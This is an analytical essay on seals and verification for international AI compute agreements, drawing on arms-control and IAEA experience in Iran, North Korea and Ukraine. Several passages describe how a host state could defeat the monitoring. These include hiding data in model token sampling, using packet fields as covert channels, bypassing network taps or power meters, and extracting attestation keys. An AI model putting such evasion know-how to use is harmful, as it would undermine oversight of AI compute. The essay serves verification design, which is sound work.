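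In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think existing physical protections will probably be insufficient for high-stakes agreements between states. They propose letting security researchers obtain randomly selected devices to attack, and regularly testing the production process by rewarding authorised groups, including intelligence agencies, for compromising it. The first proposal would remedy a frequent complaint of Johnston and Garcia, who often received one sample when they wanted dozens or even hundreds. Since an enclosure containing an AI chip costs much more than a seal, assessors would probably need empty enclosures or dummy chips for destructive tests.

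Aarne and Petrie would also publish how the production checks work, because the main adversaries are the participating states, which would know anyway. Johnston likewise advises designers to assume that the adversary understands the hardware. The Los Alamos team kept its attacks confidential but recommended publishing a summary without sensitive details so that outsiders could judge how thorough an assessment had been.

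*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems engineers still have to solve. It suggests that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, try to defeat the proposed designs. Johnston considers the word "tamper-proof" misleading because nobody can prove that a device is invincible.

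Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take two to ten person-years, with results within one to three years. Ideally, outside experts would then attack the complete solution. The experience behind VOID-3 suggests bringing them in at the start, because a weakness found in the finished enclosure could use up much of the time the project was supposed to save.

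## How can two states trust a seal that one built and the other hosts?

The Los Alamos team took the role of a host that tampers with someone else's device. When two rival states inspect each other, the host also has reason to fear the device, because the inspector's country designed it and may have hidden a sensor or transmitter inside. The host will want to examine the seal before it goes near its secrets, and this examination gives the host an excellent opportunity to alter the seal.

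### Two suspicions about one seal

Suppose two states agree to store plutonium from dismantled warheads, and the inspecting state supplies an electronic seal for each container. Each seal has a fibre-optic loop, a battery and a chip that signs a log of every opening.

The host's engineers examine the seal because they worry that a faulty battery could start a fire beside the plutonium. They also check for a hidden radiation detector that would measure the contents, or a radio that would reveal when the guards change. Arms-control specialists call this examination "certification". *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) defines it as the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment creates no safety hazard and neither stores nor transmits sensitive information.

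The inspector worries that the host has swapped the chip for one that ignores certain openings. Her side's checks are called authentication. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory defines this as the process by which the monitoring party gains appropriate confidence that a monitoring system reports the true state of the item. The IAEA uses the word more narrowly, for checking that data are valid, such as by verifying the signatures on its cameras' pictures.

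Each side's check undermines the other's. To certify the seal, the host may need to open it, perhaps with no inspector present. Under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host 30 days in advance. The Los Alamos team defeated most seals in minutes, so a month alone with the device is ample time to tamper with it. If the inspector examines the seal again afterwards, the host can't be sure that she added nothing and will want another look, so both sides want to be the last to handle it. Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories, calls certification and authentication a primary challenge and expects future treaties to need more complex, custom-built equipment.

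### Choosing at random between identical copies

The two sides can avoid this contest by making several identical copies and choosing among them at random. They design the device together and build, say, ten copies, all of which the host certifies. The inspector then picks one at random for use at the site and another to take home, where her laboratory can dismantle it. They lock the other eight away under a joint seal as spares. Before using the chosen copy, they test together that it works.

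If the host has altered one of the ten copies, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector uses it, in which case he succeeds, and a 10 per cent chance that she takes it home, in which case her laboratory exposes him. If he alters five, he succeeds only if she uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one. The chance of that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent, while his risk of exposure is 50 per cent. His risk of exposure is at least as high as his chance of success however many copies he alters. If she takes three copies home, a host who altered one still succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but his risk of exposure rises to 30 per cent.

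The same method protects the host if the inspector's side built the copies. The host can choose a few and dismantle them, which would reveal a transmitter hidden in every copy.

This reasoning assumes that a laboratory can recognise an alteration by taking the device apart. That is realistic for a metal cap seal, whose design both sides can even publish because its security depends on the random scratches inside, but much less realistic for a modern chip. Random choice also doesn't protect against a weakness that both sides overlooked in the shared design, since every copy has it.

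### Instruments that show only yes or no

Inspectors have to establish what is in a container before it is sealed. For nuclear warheads, a proper measurement would reveal the design. *Random selection as a confidence building tool* explains that if the host controls the instrument, the host's secrets are safe, but the inspector has little reason to believe the result.

One remedy is an information barrier, a device between the detector and the inspector that lets through only the kind of result both sides agreed on in advance. The detector might record a full radiation spectrum, but the inspector sees only a green light if the object meets the agreed criteria or a red light if it does not. Both sides then have to trust the barrier.

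Britain and Norway developed one together. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they tested their ideas on cobalt-60, a radioactive material not used in warheads, so engineers from a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could discuss every technical problem freely. The two countries also practised inspections between 2008 and 2010. Norway first played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon while British inspectors watched, and then they swapped roles. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* describes the planning a host needs before letting inspectors into a sensitive building, which specialists call managed access.

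Simpler information barriers are easier to check. Some researchers have proposed building them from 1980s computers, whose parts are large enough to examine. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) avoid digital signal processing altogether. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size. Either side could X-ray them, cut them open or test them against the published design.

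The circuit works with a pulsed neutron source. Slow neutrons reach the detector later than fast ones, and uranium absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the number arriving in a given time window depends on the material in the beam. The circuit discards every signal outside windows that the two sides have agreed on and displays only a count. Raw signals, which could reveal secrets, pass through only 15 of the components. A uranium foil whose thickness the inspector does not know prevents her from interpreting individual counts, but she can still compare one object with another. In laboratory tests the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake.

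Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component at the factory or during shipping. They also say they have not worked out how to certify the circuit or authenticate the detector, cables and power supply connected to it.

Random choice can protect the measurement as well as the instrument. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a method in which the host beams neutrons through the warhead under inspection and through a reference warhead. He preloads the detectors with counts that form a photographic negative of the pattern he expects. A genuine warhead fills in the negative, so the final reading reveals nothing about the design. Just before the test, the inspector randomly assigns the detectors to the warheads. A host with a fake warhead could prepare one detector to match it, but half the time the inspector would pair that detector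 with the genuine reference warhead. If she repeated the test five times with a fresh choice each time, he would have a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding detection.

The inspector also has to know that the reference warhead is genuine. Kowitt and colleagues mention taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. Between inspections, she must be able to recognise that warhead and know that nobody has changed it. Arms-control specialists use tags and seals for these purposes. NTI defines a tag as any feature, natural or added, that identifies an item such as a weapon or its canister; the simplest example is a serial number. A tag on the canister should worry the host less than one on the weapon, because inspectors can read it without seeing the weapon. But it identifies the weapon only if a seal keeps the canister closed, so even a sophisticated measurement depends on a seal that both sides accept.

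### The plutonium store at Mayak

The United States and Russia faced this problem in the late 1990s, when they planned seals for a new storage facility for weapons material at Mayak in Russia. The Russians would run the facility, and the Americans wanted assurance that the material stayed there. In 1999 experts from both countries exchanged ideas about seals for the containers, the covers of the "nests" in which the containers would stand, and the monitoring equipment.

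Both countries listed a Russian device, the Smart Bolt, as a candidate for the containers. The Americans also proposed the metal cap seal, and the Russians listed three more of their own models. American laboratories then tested American candidates but not the Smart Bolt. Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) write in *TID Environmental Performance Testing* that they received very little information from Russia at the level of detail they needed to plan the tests. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 70 test units included Cobra seals, metal cap seals, adhesive tapes and a type of electronic tag.

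All the seals survived the planned radiation tests, and the Cobra seals still worked after more than 200 times the dose they would receive in 50 years at Mayak. In the mechanical tests, many wire loops failed, mainly because of the small fittings that secured the wire, and three Cobra seals broke. The electronic tags were sensitive to static electricity.

Tanner and colleagues recommended the metal cap seal for the containers. They expected rough handling to damage adhesive seals, and they feared that the electronic tag's reader and software would become obsolete during the store's 50-year life. A state that maintains the only working reader would also have an advantage over the other. For cabinets with monitoring equipment they preferred Cobra seals, with adhesive tape for short absences such as lunch breaks.

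None of the tested loop seals suited the nest covers. The laboratory suggested changing the covers to make room for standard seals, but the builders could not do so without significant extra cost and delay. Tanner and colleagues concluded that no internationally accepted seal would work there, even though the agreed rules still required one. Server racks designed without a place to attach a seal could create the same problem.

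The tests also did not settle whether Russia would trust the seals. The Russian bodies responsible for the store had to accept the results, the recommendations and any further testing before anyone could use the seals. They had no obvious reason to do so, because American engineers had tested American devices in their own country's laboratories, and the report left out the Los Alamos defeat tests. The results would have carried more weight with Moscow if Russian engineers had run the same tests on the same batch, although 70 units were few to share.

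When agreement is difficult, negotiators may choose whichever seal neither side objects to. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) describes measures that look reassuring but provide little security. They are easier to negotiate than rigorous ones, and they can build confidence as a first step while engineers develop something better. But governments may stop there and rely on a seal that nobody has seriously tried to defeat.

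### An agency is a different kind of inspector

The IAEA has an easier task because its inspectors do not work for the host's main rival. Most of what they check in a power plant is not a weapons secret, although it can be commercially sensitive. The Agency's Board of Governors can also consider a disputed finding, whereas under a treaty between two rivals, the two governments have to settle a dispute over a broken seal themselves.

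In the European Union, the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates share equipment, and both used the VACOSS electronic seal. Euratom's safeguards cover all civil nuclear material in its member states, so the two inspect many of the same plants. Richter explains that an agreement coordinates their work to avoid needless duplication. The IAEA deals with governments, whereas the European Commission can deal directly with plant operators.

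If two inspectorates share a seal, the operator has to accommodate only one seal instead of two, and with asymmetric keys neither inspectorate can forge the seal's log. Sharing is easier to accept because all the parties want to know whether material is missing, and none of them gains from a leak of the plant's secrets.

Two rivals do not share this interest, but inspecting each other may restrain them both. A government that demands very intrusive equipment abroad has to accept similar equipment at home, and a government that hides a microphone in its seals can expect to find one in the seals it receives. However, mutual inspection can also lead the two sides to agree on weak measures that suit them equally well.

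Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how states have managed secrecy concerns. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Governments also accepted foreign inspectors and equipment close to sensitive sites. Baker concludes that, with certain preparations, AI treaties would raise secrecy concerns no worse than those states have already managed.

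Baker's evidence includes the record of past verification systems. For each of the three types of treaty he studied (non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans), the strongest system had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker earlier systems missed some, notably secret nuclear facilities. States also tended to begin with modest measures, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends building a limited system for AI early, so that states can strengthen it quickly if they later want to.

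The record is limited evidence because it omits any violation that nobody discovered. Baker also notes that states currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security, so they may accept less of a burden to protect it. His conclusion about secrecy depends largely on engineers first developing secure inspection methods that protect private data, which is the hardest part. Unlike a missile, a trained AI model is a file, so a device that copied it could give the rival the whole asset.

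### Can rivals build a chip that both trust?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how two states could verify the same hardware and software. They suggest that technical teams from rival states could design the hardware and software together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or that the states could publish the design and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a serious flaw. Outsiders might discover weaknesses that both governments had missed.

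But a good design does not guarantee a good chip. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so the method of taking one copy home fails. Even if a laboratory strips that copy layer by layer and finds it clean, the chip still in use may be different.

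Random checks of chips can help if a cheat has to alter many of them. If one altered chip is enough, for example because it gives an intruder access to a whole group of AI chips, Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to rely on inspecting finished chips. The two states could instead monitor production together, but chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC depend on trade secrets, and their governments would probably resist. Simpler chips with larger features are easier to inspect but slower.

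Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about advanced chips in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They cite a survey by Ilhan and co-authors, who found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. One possible attack changes the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture without adding any components.

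Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of installing two or more independent systems that record the same data when neither side trusts the other's hardware. If their results differ, both sides know that something is wrong. A third system from a neutral country could help them identify which system disagrees with the other two.

### Designs that need no shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues base their whole design on this principle. They place a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world. A processor that the inspector trusts calculates hashes of the passing data, which are short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. She can later pick some of the hashes and ask him to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks whether the computations followed the rules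 without showing them to her.

The host has to make sure that the inspector's processor sends only hashes. The host checks this with a passive optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the other. The splitter gives the host a copy of everything the processor sends, and the host compares it with hashes calculated from its own data. The host also relays the hashes through its own equipment at regular times, which removes any message hidden in their timing. A second splitter gives the inspector's processor a copy of what the relay sent, so the host can't alter the hashes unnoticed.

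The inspector in turn has to prevent the host from hiding messages in ordinary internet traffic. Data packets contain fields whose values are largely arbitrary, such as the number at which a connection starts counting. A host could use these fields to smuggle out the results of a secret computation, so the gateway overwrites them with random values. But if either side chose those values, it could use them to send hidden messages.

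The two sides therefore generate the random numbers jointly, using a coin-flip protocol. Suppose the host's device picks 1011 and the inspector's picks 0110. Each first sends the other a commitment that fixes its choice without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither can control the result unless it can predict the other's choice.

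Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far they have only simulated parts of the system, at about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They note that existing equipment already does similar work at that speed, but the complete gateway still needs to be tested and seriously attacked.

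By their own estimates, a host could also hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token, the small unit of text that a model produces. This is possible because AI models generate text with some randomness, and tiny numerical differences mean that a repeated computation may not match the original exactly. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the host could hide 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the host runs every chip at full capacity and controls all the output. The remedy is to make the computations exactly repeatable, which developers have achieved under some fixed conditions.

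### What inspectors still have to watch

A gateway is useless if data can leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that all traffic passes through the gateway and that someone physically monitors the site. They mention radio, power lines and heat as possible hidden channels, but leave blocking them to others.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this monitoring. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cables of the verification equipment, the people who enter, and what they touch. Other sensors would raise an alarm if the servers emitted suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would occasionally check random samples of the splitters, sensors and any seals, and confirm who made each device. Neither side would trust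 a chip it had not made, even after an inspection.

Cankaya describes tamper-evident seals and cameras as helpful layers of protection but does not rely on them alone. He doubts that anyone will soon guarantee that hardware is safe from a highly capable state without physically guarding it. He also notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica and use only attacks that work reliably. Still, a state that wants to stay undetected has to get past every layer each time, and a single mistake could expose it.

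False alarms would remain a problem. A hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A host could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, just as it could blame a dark Puck on its plugs. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system until they know its usual errors, and to agree in advance on how to investigate, but he leaves the details of an investigation open. Rival states negotiating a treaty may find those details as hard to agree on as the equipment.

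### One trusted device or none

FlexHEG takes the first approach, in which both sides trust the same device. Its main advantage over the gateway is that it could enforce rules and keep working if a state expelled the inspectors. The gateway can only collect evidence and needs continued access to the site.

Both sides would have to trust the processor and the enclosure around it. The host would worry that the processor leaked secrets, and the inspector would worry that the host had extracted the key. Neither could rule out these problems by examining the finished chip. Cankaya argues that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He recommends that the field give such general-purpose processors a much lower priority.

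The second approach looks more practical for data centres in the next few years, because engineers could fit the equipment to existing servers and neither government would have to trust the other's claims about a factory. This would change if someone found a way to verify the production of advanced chips without revealing trade secrets. Harack and colleagues think such a method would allow very efficient verification. It would also remove the strongest objection to flexHEG.

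The second approach still requires both sides to trust the splitters, walls and cables. They can because these parts are simple enough to take apart and understand completely, like the 500 components of the analog circuit or the two halves of a metal cap seal. Between inspections, both sides also need to know that the splitter in the cabinet is the one they examined.

A copper seal on the cabinet door would help with this without adding a chip that either state has to trust. If the two states could not agree on one seal, each could attach its own to the same door. Neither could then open the cabinet secretly without defeating the other's seal.

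## What happens when inspectors are shut out?

Two seals on the same cabinet door protect its contents only if both inspectors can come back and examine them. A host that shuts inspectors out of the building doesn't need to defeat either seal. The IAEA has dealt with cases ranging from a single cracked seal to the loss of nearly all access to a country.

### What inspectors do about a broken seal

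Suppose an inspector finds a cracked seal on a canister of plutonium oxide. She photographs the seal, takes it back for examination and asks the operator what happened. The state should already have told the IAEA, because paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153 requires a special report without delay if the containment has changed unexpectedly and someone could have removed material. If the operator blames a forklift accident, that is easier to believe if the plant reported it the same afternoon than if nobody mentioned it for three months.

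She then compares the explanation with the camera's pictures, the second seal if there is one, and the plant's records. If doubts remain, she weighs the canister and measures its radiation again. A matching result shows that the plutonium is still in the canister and has not been diverted, even if nobody finds out how the seal cracked. She fits a new seal, and continuity of knowledge begins again with the new measurement.

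Sometimes an inspector cannot measure the material because the cask is welded shut or the host keeps her out. The IAEA has then lost continuity of knowledge, and has to tell its Board of Governors if it cannot restore it. INFCIRC/153 lets the Agency seek a special inspection if the state's information, including its explanations, is inadequate. The Board can demand urgent action. If the Agency still cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the Board may report the state to the United Nations Security Council without proof that any was.

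How long the Agency can wait depends on the material. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope U-235), it aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, which the IAEA sets at 25 kilograms of U-235 for highly enriched uranium.

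### Iran before the bombing

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, but in February 2021 it stopped allowing much of it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) lists what inspectors lost. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so they could no longer visit undeclared locations. It also stopped giving early notice of new facilities and barred inspectors from the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

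Cameras in those workshops kept running for a while under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings and never gave them to the IAEA. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and wrecked some of the cameras. When Iran presented the remains of one, the part that stored its pictures was missing. A year later, after the Board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras.

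Inspectors visited the enrichment plants almost daily until June 2025 and could measure the uranium there, so the Agency had a good account of it. Its account of the centrifuges was poor by then, and according to the June 2026 report, the Agency cannot say how many Iran has. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of uranium whenever they get to it, but to know how many centrifuges a workshop has built in four years, they need to have watched the workshop or to trust its records.

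### Iran after the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed for years to explain undeclared nuclear material at undeclared locations. The same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to a visit. Israel attacked the next day, and the inspectors never went. The United States bombed three facilities on 22 June.

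The IAEA halted its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Iran did not expel them, but on 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The Agency asked Iran for a special report on the enriched uranium and reminded it in late July that the one-month goal had already passed.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Inspectors returned to some of the 13 facilities that the attacks had not affected, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board passed a new resolution. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every unaffected facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material, but none of the damaged facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and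 inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power plant in early June.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The whole stock contained up to 265 kilograms of U-235, more than ten significant quantities. A year later, the Agency could not state the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026).

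Two days later the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt a resolution with the same title as the June report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The resolution called on Iran to provide full information and access without delay. Inspectors had no access to any facility in the next quarter, as the four Western governments behind the following resolution complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board then referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

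At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). His 13 November report shows little change. Inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in three months but had received no information about any other facility, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the Agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant. The Agency never had continuity of knowledge there, because no inspector has ever been inside, and it does not know exactly where the plant is.

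Satellite pictures have partly replaced the inspectors. In February 2026 analysts saw regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA asked for access to check the contents, because the pictures could not show what the vehicles carried. Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan.

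Iran argues that normal inspections are untenable while it is under threat of attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in late November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The IAEA replies that Iran's obligations do not depend on the removal of threats. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may well have other motives for refusing, but a precise list of where a country keeps its uranium does help anyone planning to bomb it as well as inspectors. An American offer of $20 million for information about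 the programme has also given Iran another reason to call the inspectors spies.

Grossi proposes returning by "gradual measures". The Agency wants Iran first to report what it has and where, and then to discuss how inspectors could enter damaged buildings and check the report. If they found all 440.9 kilograms, they could seal the material and start a new record. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because bombs may have burst containers or buried them. Some 42 kilograms at 60 per cent enrichment, less than a tenth of the stock, contain one significant quantity, so inspectors would have to account for the stock quite precisely to rule out that someone had taken enough for a weapon.

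### North Korea and Ukraine

North Korea removed seals and cameras more abruptly. In December 2002 it cut seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, including those guarding some 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained plutonium, and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown of the complex, but in April 2009 North Korea told them to take down their equipment and leave. Other governments knew about both the 2002 and 2009 actions within days.

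Ukraine lost control of two nuclear sites that it still wanted the IAEA to monitor. Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site for about five weeks in 2022 and have held the Zaporizhzhia power plant since that March. Inspectors could not travel freely to either site, so the IAEA depended on data sent remotely by its cameras and other instruments. The links failed for part of that spring and the Agency had to get them restored, though a camera that still has power can store pictures that fill such a gap later. Since September 2022 the IAEA has also stationed staff at Zaporizhzhia.

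The cases differ in what the IAEA could hope to recover:

| Case | What happened to the monitoring | What the IAEA could not establish | What could restore its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's centrifuge workshops, from 2021 | Iran withheld recordings and removed cameras | How many machines Iran had built | Production records that inspectors could only partly check |
| Iran's bombed sites, from June 2025 | Inspectors could not return to check any surviving devices | Where the uranium was and how much remained | New measurements |
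| North Korea, 2002 and 2009 | The government cut seals or ordered the equipment out | Whether it was separating more plutonium | Access to the plants and the material |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Equipment stayed in place, but links failed at times | What had happened during an interruption, until the data arrived | Stored data, repaired links and visits |

None of these losses required the kind of secret defeat that the Los Alamos team practised. The missing storage part at Karaj raises questions, but the inspectors could see it was missing. North Korea had stopped trying to look compliant, so it could cut the wires openly.

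Seals have some value even against a government that shuts inspectors out. Without them, North Korea might have moved the fuel rods between two visits and denied it. Because the rods were sealed, it had to break the agreement publicly, which gave other governments time to respond, although they did not prevent a bomb. Seals give this warning only if inspectors can check them. Some of the IAEA's seals in Iran may have survived the bombing undisturbed, but they are not evidence that the uranium is still there until an inspector examines them.

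### Weighing one seal against everything else

Most broken seals turn up in countries that still admit inspectors. There the IAEA considers the seal as part of its evaluation of the whole state. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the IAEA compares roughly once a year: the state's declarations, the IAEA's own inspections and measurements, and everything else, such as satellite pictures, scientific articles, trade data and tips from other governments.

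A calculation with invented numbers shows why the comparison helps. Suppose a thief has opened one canister in 1,000, and accidents break 1 per cent of seals. Inspectors who check 1,000 canisters will then find about 11 broken seals, one of them broken by the thief, so a broken seal alone means a 1 in 11 chance of theft. Now suppose a satellite has photographed an undeclared lorry at the storeroom. If such a picture exists for 80 per cent of thefts but only 5 per cent of accidents, it is 16 times as likely after a theft, and the chance of theft rises to about 62 per cent. Neither piece of evidence would justify an accusation, but together they would justify measuring that canister first.

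The calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the seal broke because a lorry was bringing in a replacement crane, a delivery the plant forgot to declare, the same innocent event explains both.

The kind of material also matters. For each state, the IAEA identifies the possible routes to material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. It classes routes as near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) or long-term (more than five years). A team of specialists, the State evaluation group, assigns more frequent and intensive checks to short routes and sensitive materials. A broken seal on separated plutonium therefore worries evaluators more than one on fresh fuel for a power reactor. To make the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped the Agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times. An AI agreement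 would need a similar estimate of how quickly a state could assemble an undeclared data centre and train a model in it.

The evaluation can also reach a conclusion that no seal could support. The IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran concerned places that had no seals because Iran had never declared them. The result can be inconclusive too. For 2025, the Agency reported that it could not draw a conclusion about the previously declared material in Iran that it had been unable to verify, as the Board noted.

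Krawec recommends the same layering for AI and looks for equivalents to 24 of the IAEA's tools. She thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of model releases, patents, company announcements and chip shipments. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard each one. She rates voluntary reports from AI developers as moderately feasible. She considers a confidential inventory of all the chips, servers and network equipment in a data centre the least feasible of her three main examples, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

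This ranking is discouraging for seals, which depend on such an inventory. But the host cannot switch off the database in a crisis. Krawec also suggests studying whether thermal and radar images can reveal how much energy a data centre uses. If they can, outsiders could tell that a closed site was still running, much as analysts could see lorries at Isfahan. They would not know whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

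### If an AI data centre closed its doors

Making a bomb from Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium would still require steps such as converting it to metal and building the weapon, probably after further enrichment. Sealed AI servers need no such conversion, so a host could expel the inspectors and start a prohibited training run the same day. An ordinary tamper-evident seal would not stop the servers from running.

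Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, each performing a sustained 400 trillion operations per second, and an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The site would reach that limit in 29 days, about as long as the IAEA allows itself to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium. The Board took 15 months after its finding against Iran to make the referral, and according to the UK government statement, it held back at five meetings to give Iran more time. In that period the data centre could complete 15 such runs. Waiting was defensible in Iran's case because diplomacy might have worked, but the parties to an AI agreement would have to decide much sooner how to treat a loss of inspector access.

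When the inspectors came back, they could reconstruct the account of the hardware by counting the chips and comparing them with the register, but they might not be able to reconstruct how the chips had been used. Finding a model in its declared place doesn't show that the host has no other copy, and inspectors cannot measure a month of unobserved computing afterwards the way they can measure a canister of plutonium. The AI inspectors would be in the same position as the IAEA at Iran's centrifuge workshops, where it had not watched production and could only ask about it.

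A sealed recorder could keep records while inspectors were away, if the host left it alone. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design, for instance, could continue to store signed totals, and an inspector could check its enclosure and collect the totals on her return. This would be useful in a situation like Ukraine's, where the site's owner wants the record to survive. It would help much less if the host had expelled the inspectors, because a host willing to face the consequences of that could also dismantle the recorder, and would have a strong reason to do so before training anything forbidden.

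The parties could agree beforehand, for example, to treat any gap in the data as if every chip had run at full capacity throughout, and to deduct that much computation from the host's future allowance. This would discourage a state from cutting the monitoring link for a small advantage, and it needs no evidence about what the chips did. But it would also punish a country whose cable had failed or whose data centre a rival had bombed. And a state that had already trained the model it wanted might be willing to accept the deduction.

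If chips stopped working when they lost contact with inspectors, the response to a lockout would not depend on a slow political decision. But an accident, or a rival able to cut the connection, could also shut down a country's AI services, so accepting such chips would be a much larger concession than accepting a seal.

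## What would have to be sealed in an AI data centre?

Building a weapon from a sealed canister of plutonium requires taking the plutonium out, so a seal on the lid and a camera at the storeroom door cover most ways of misusing it. The operator of an AI accelerator can break an agreement without removing it from its rack, by loading a different program, and the server looks the same from outside. An enrichment plant is a closer parallel than a canister, since its operator could use the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to produce uranium for a weapon. Inspectors at such plants have to measure the uranium as well as seal equipment.

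The seals would have to protect the equipment that records what the chips compute, because a seal on a running server does not show what its chips are doing.

A seal alone is enough when the chips are switched off, because a chip without power computes nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes switching hardware off as the fallback where inspectors cannot verify what it is doing. Someone then has to check that it stays off. A seal on a disconnected power cable, or on a cage of unused accelerators, would serve this purpose in much the same way as a seal on a canister.

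### The equipment that needs protecting

Suppose an agreement lets a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. Several kinds of equipment could help an inspector check compliance, and a host could attack each in a different way.

Recent accelerators contain a secret key they can use to sign a statement of which software they have loaded, a process called remote attestation. A host would attack it by extracting the key. Harack and colleagues note that remote attestation on Nvidia's Hopper chips is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

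The host could route data around a monitoring processor, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor, while leaving the processor intact. A network tap, which copies the traffic between servers, has the same weakness, and one extra cable might be enough to bypass it.

A power meter gives a cruder check. If a server draws 10 kilowatts all day, it uses 240 kilowatt-hours. If its declared jobs account for only 180, the inspector can ask what the other 60 were for. But a host who can reach the wiring could power the server from a point before the meter, so the seal has to protect the wiring too. Cameras can show whether anyone has touched the other devices, though they cannot measure computing.

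In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four co-authors combine such devices with human sources in six layers, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The table adds what inspectors would have to seal for each layer, inferred from how that layer works.

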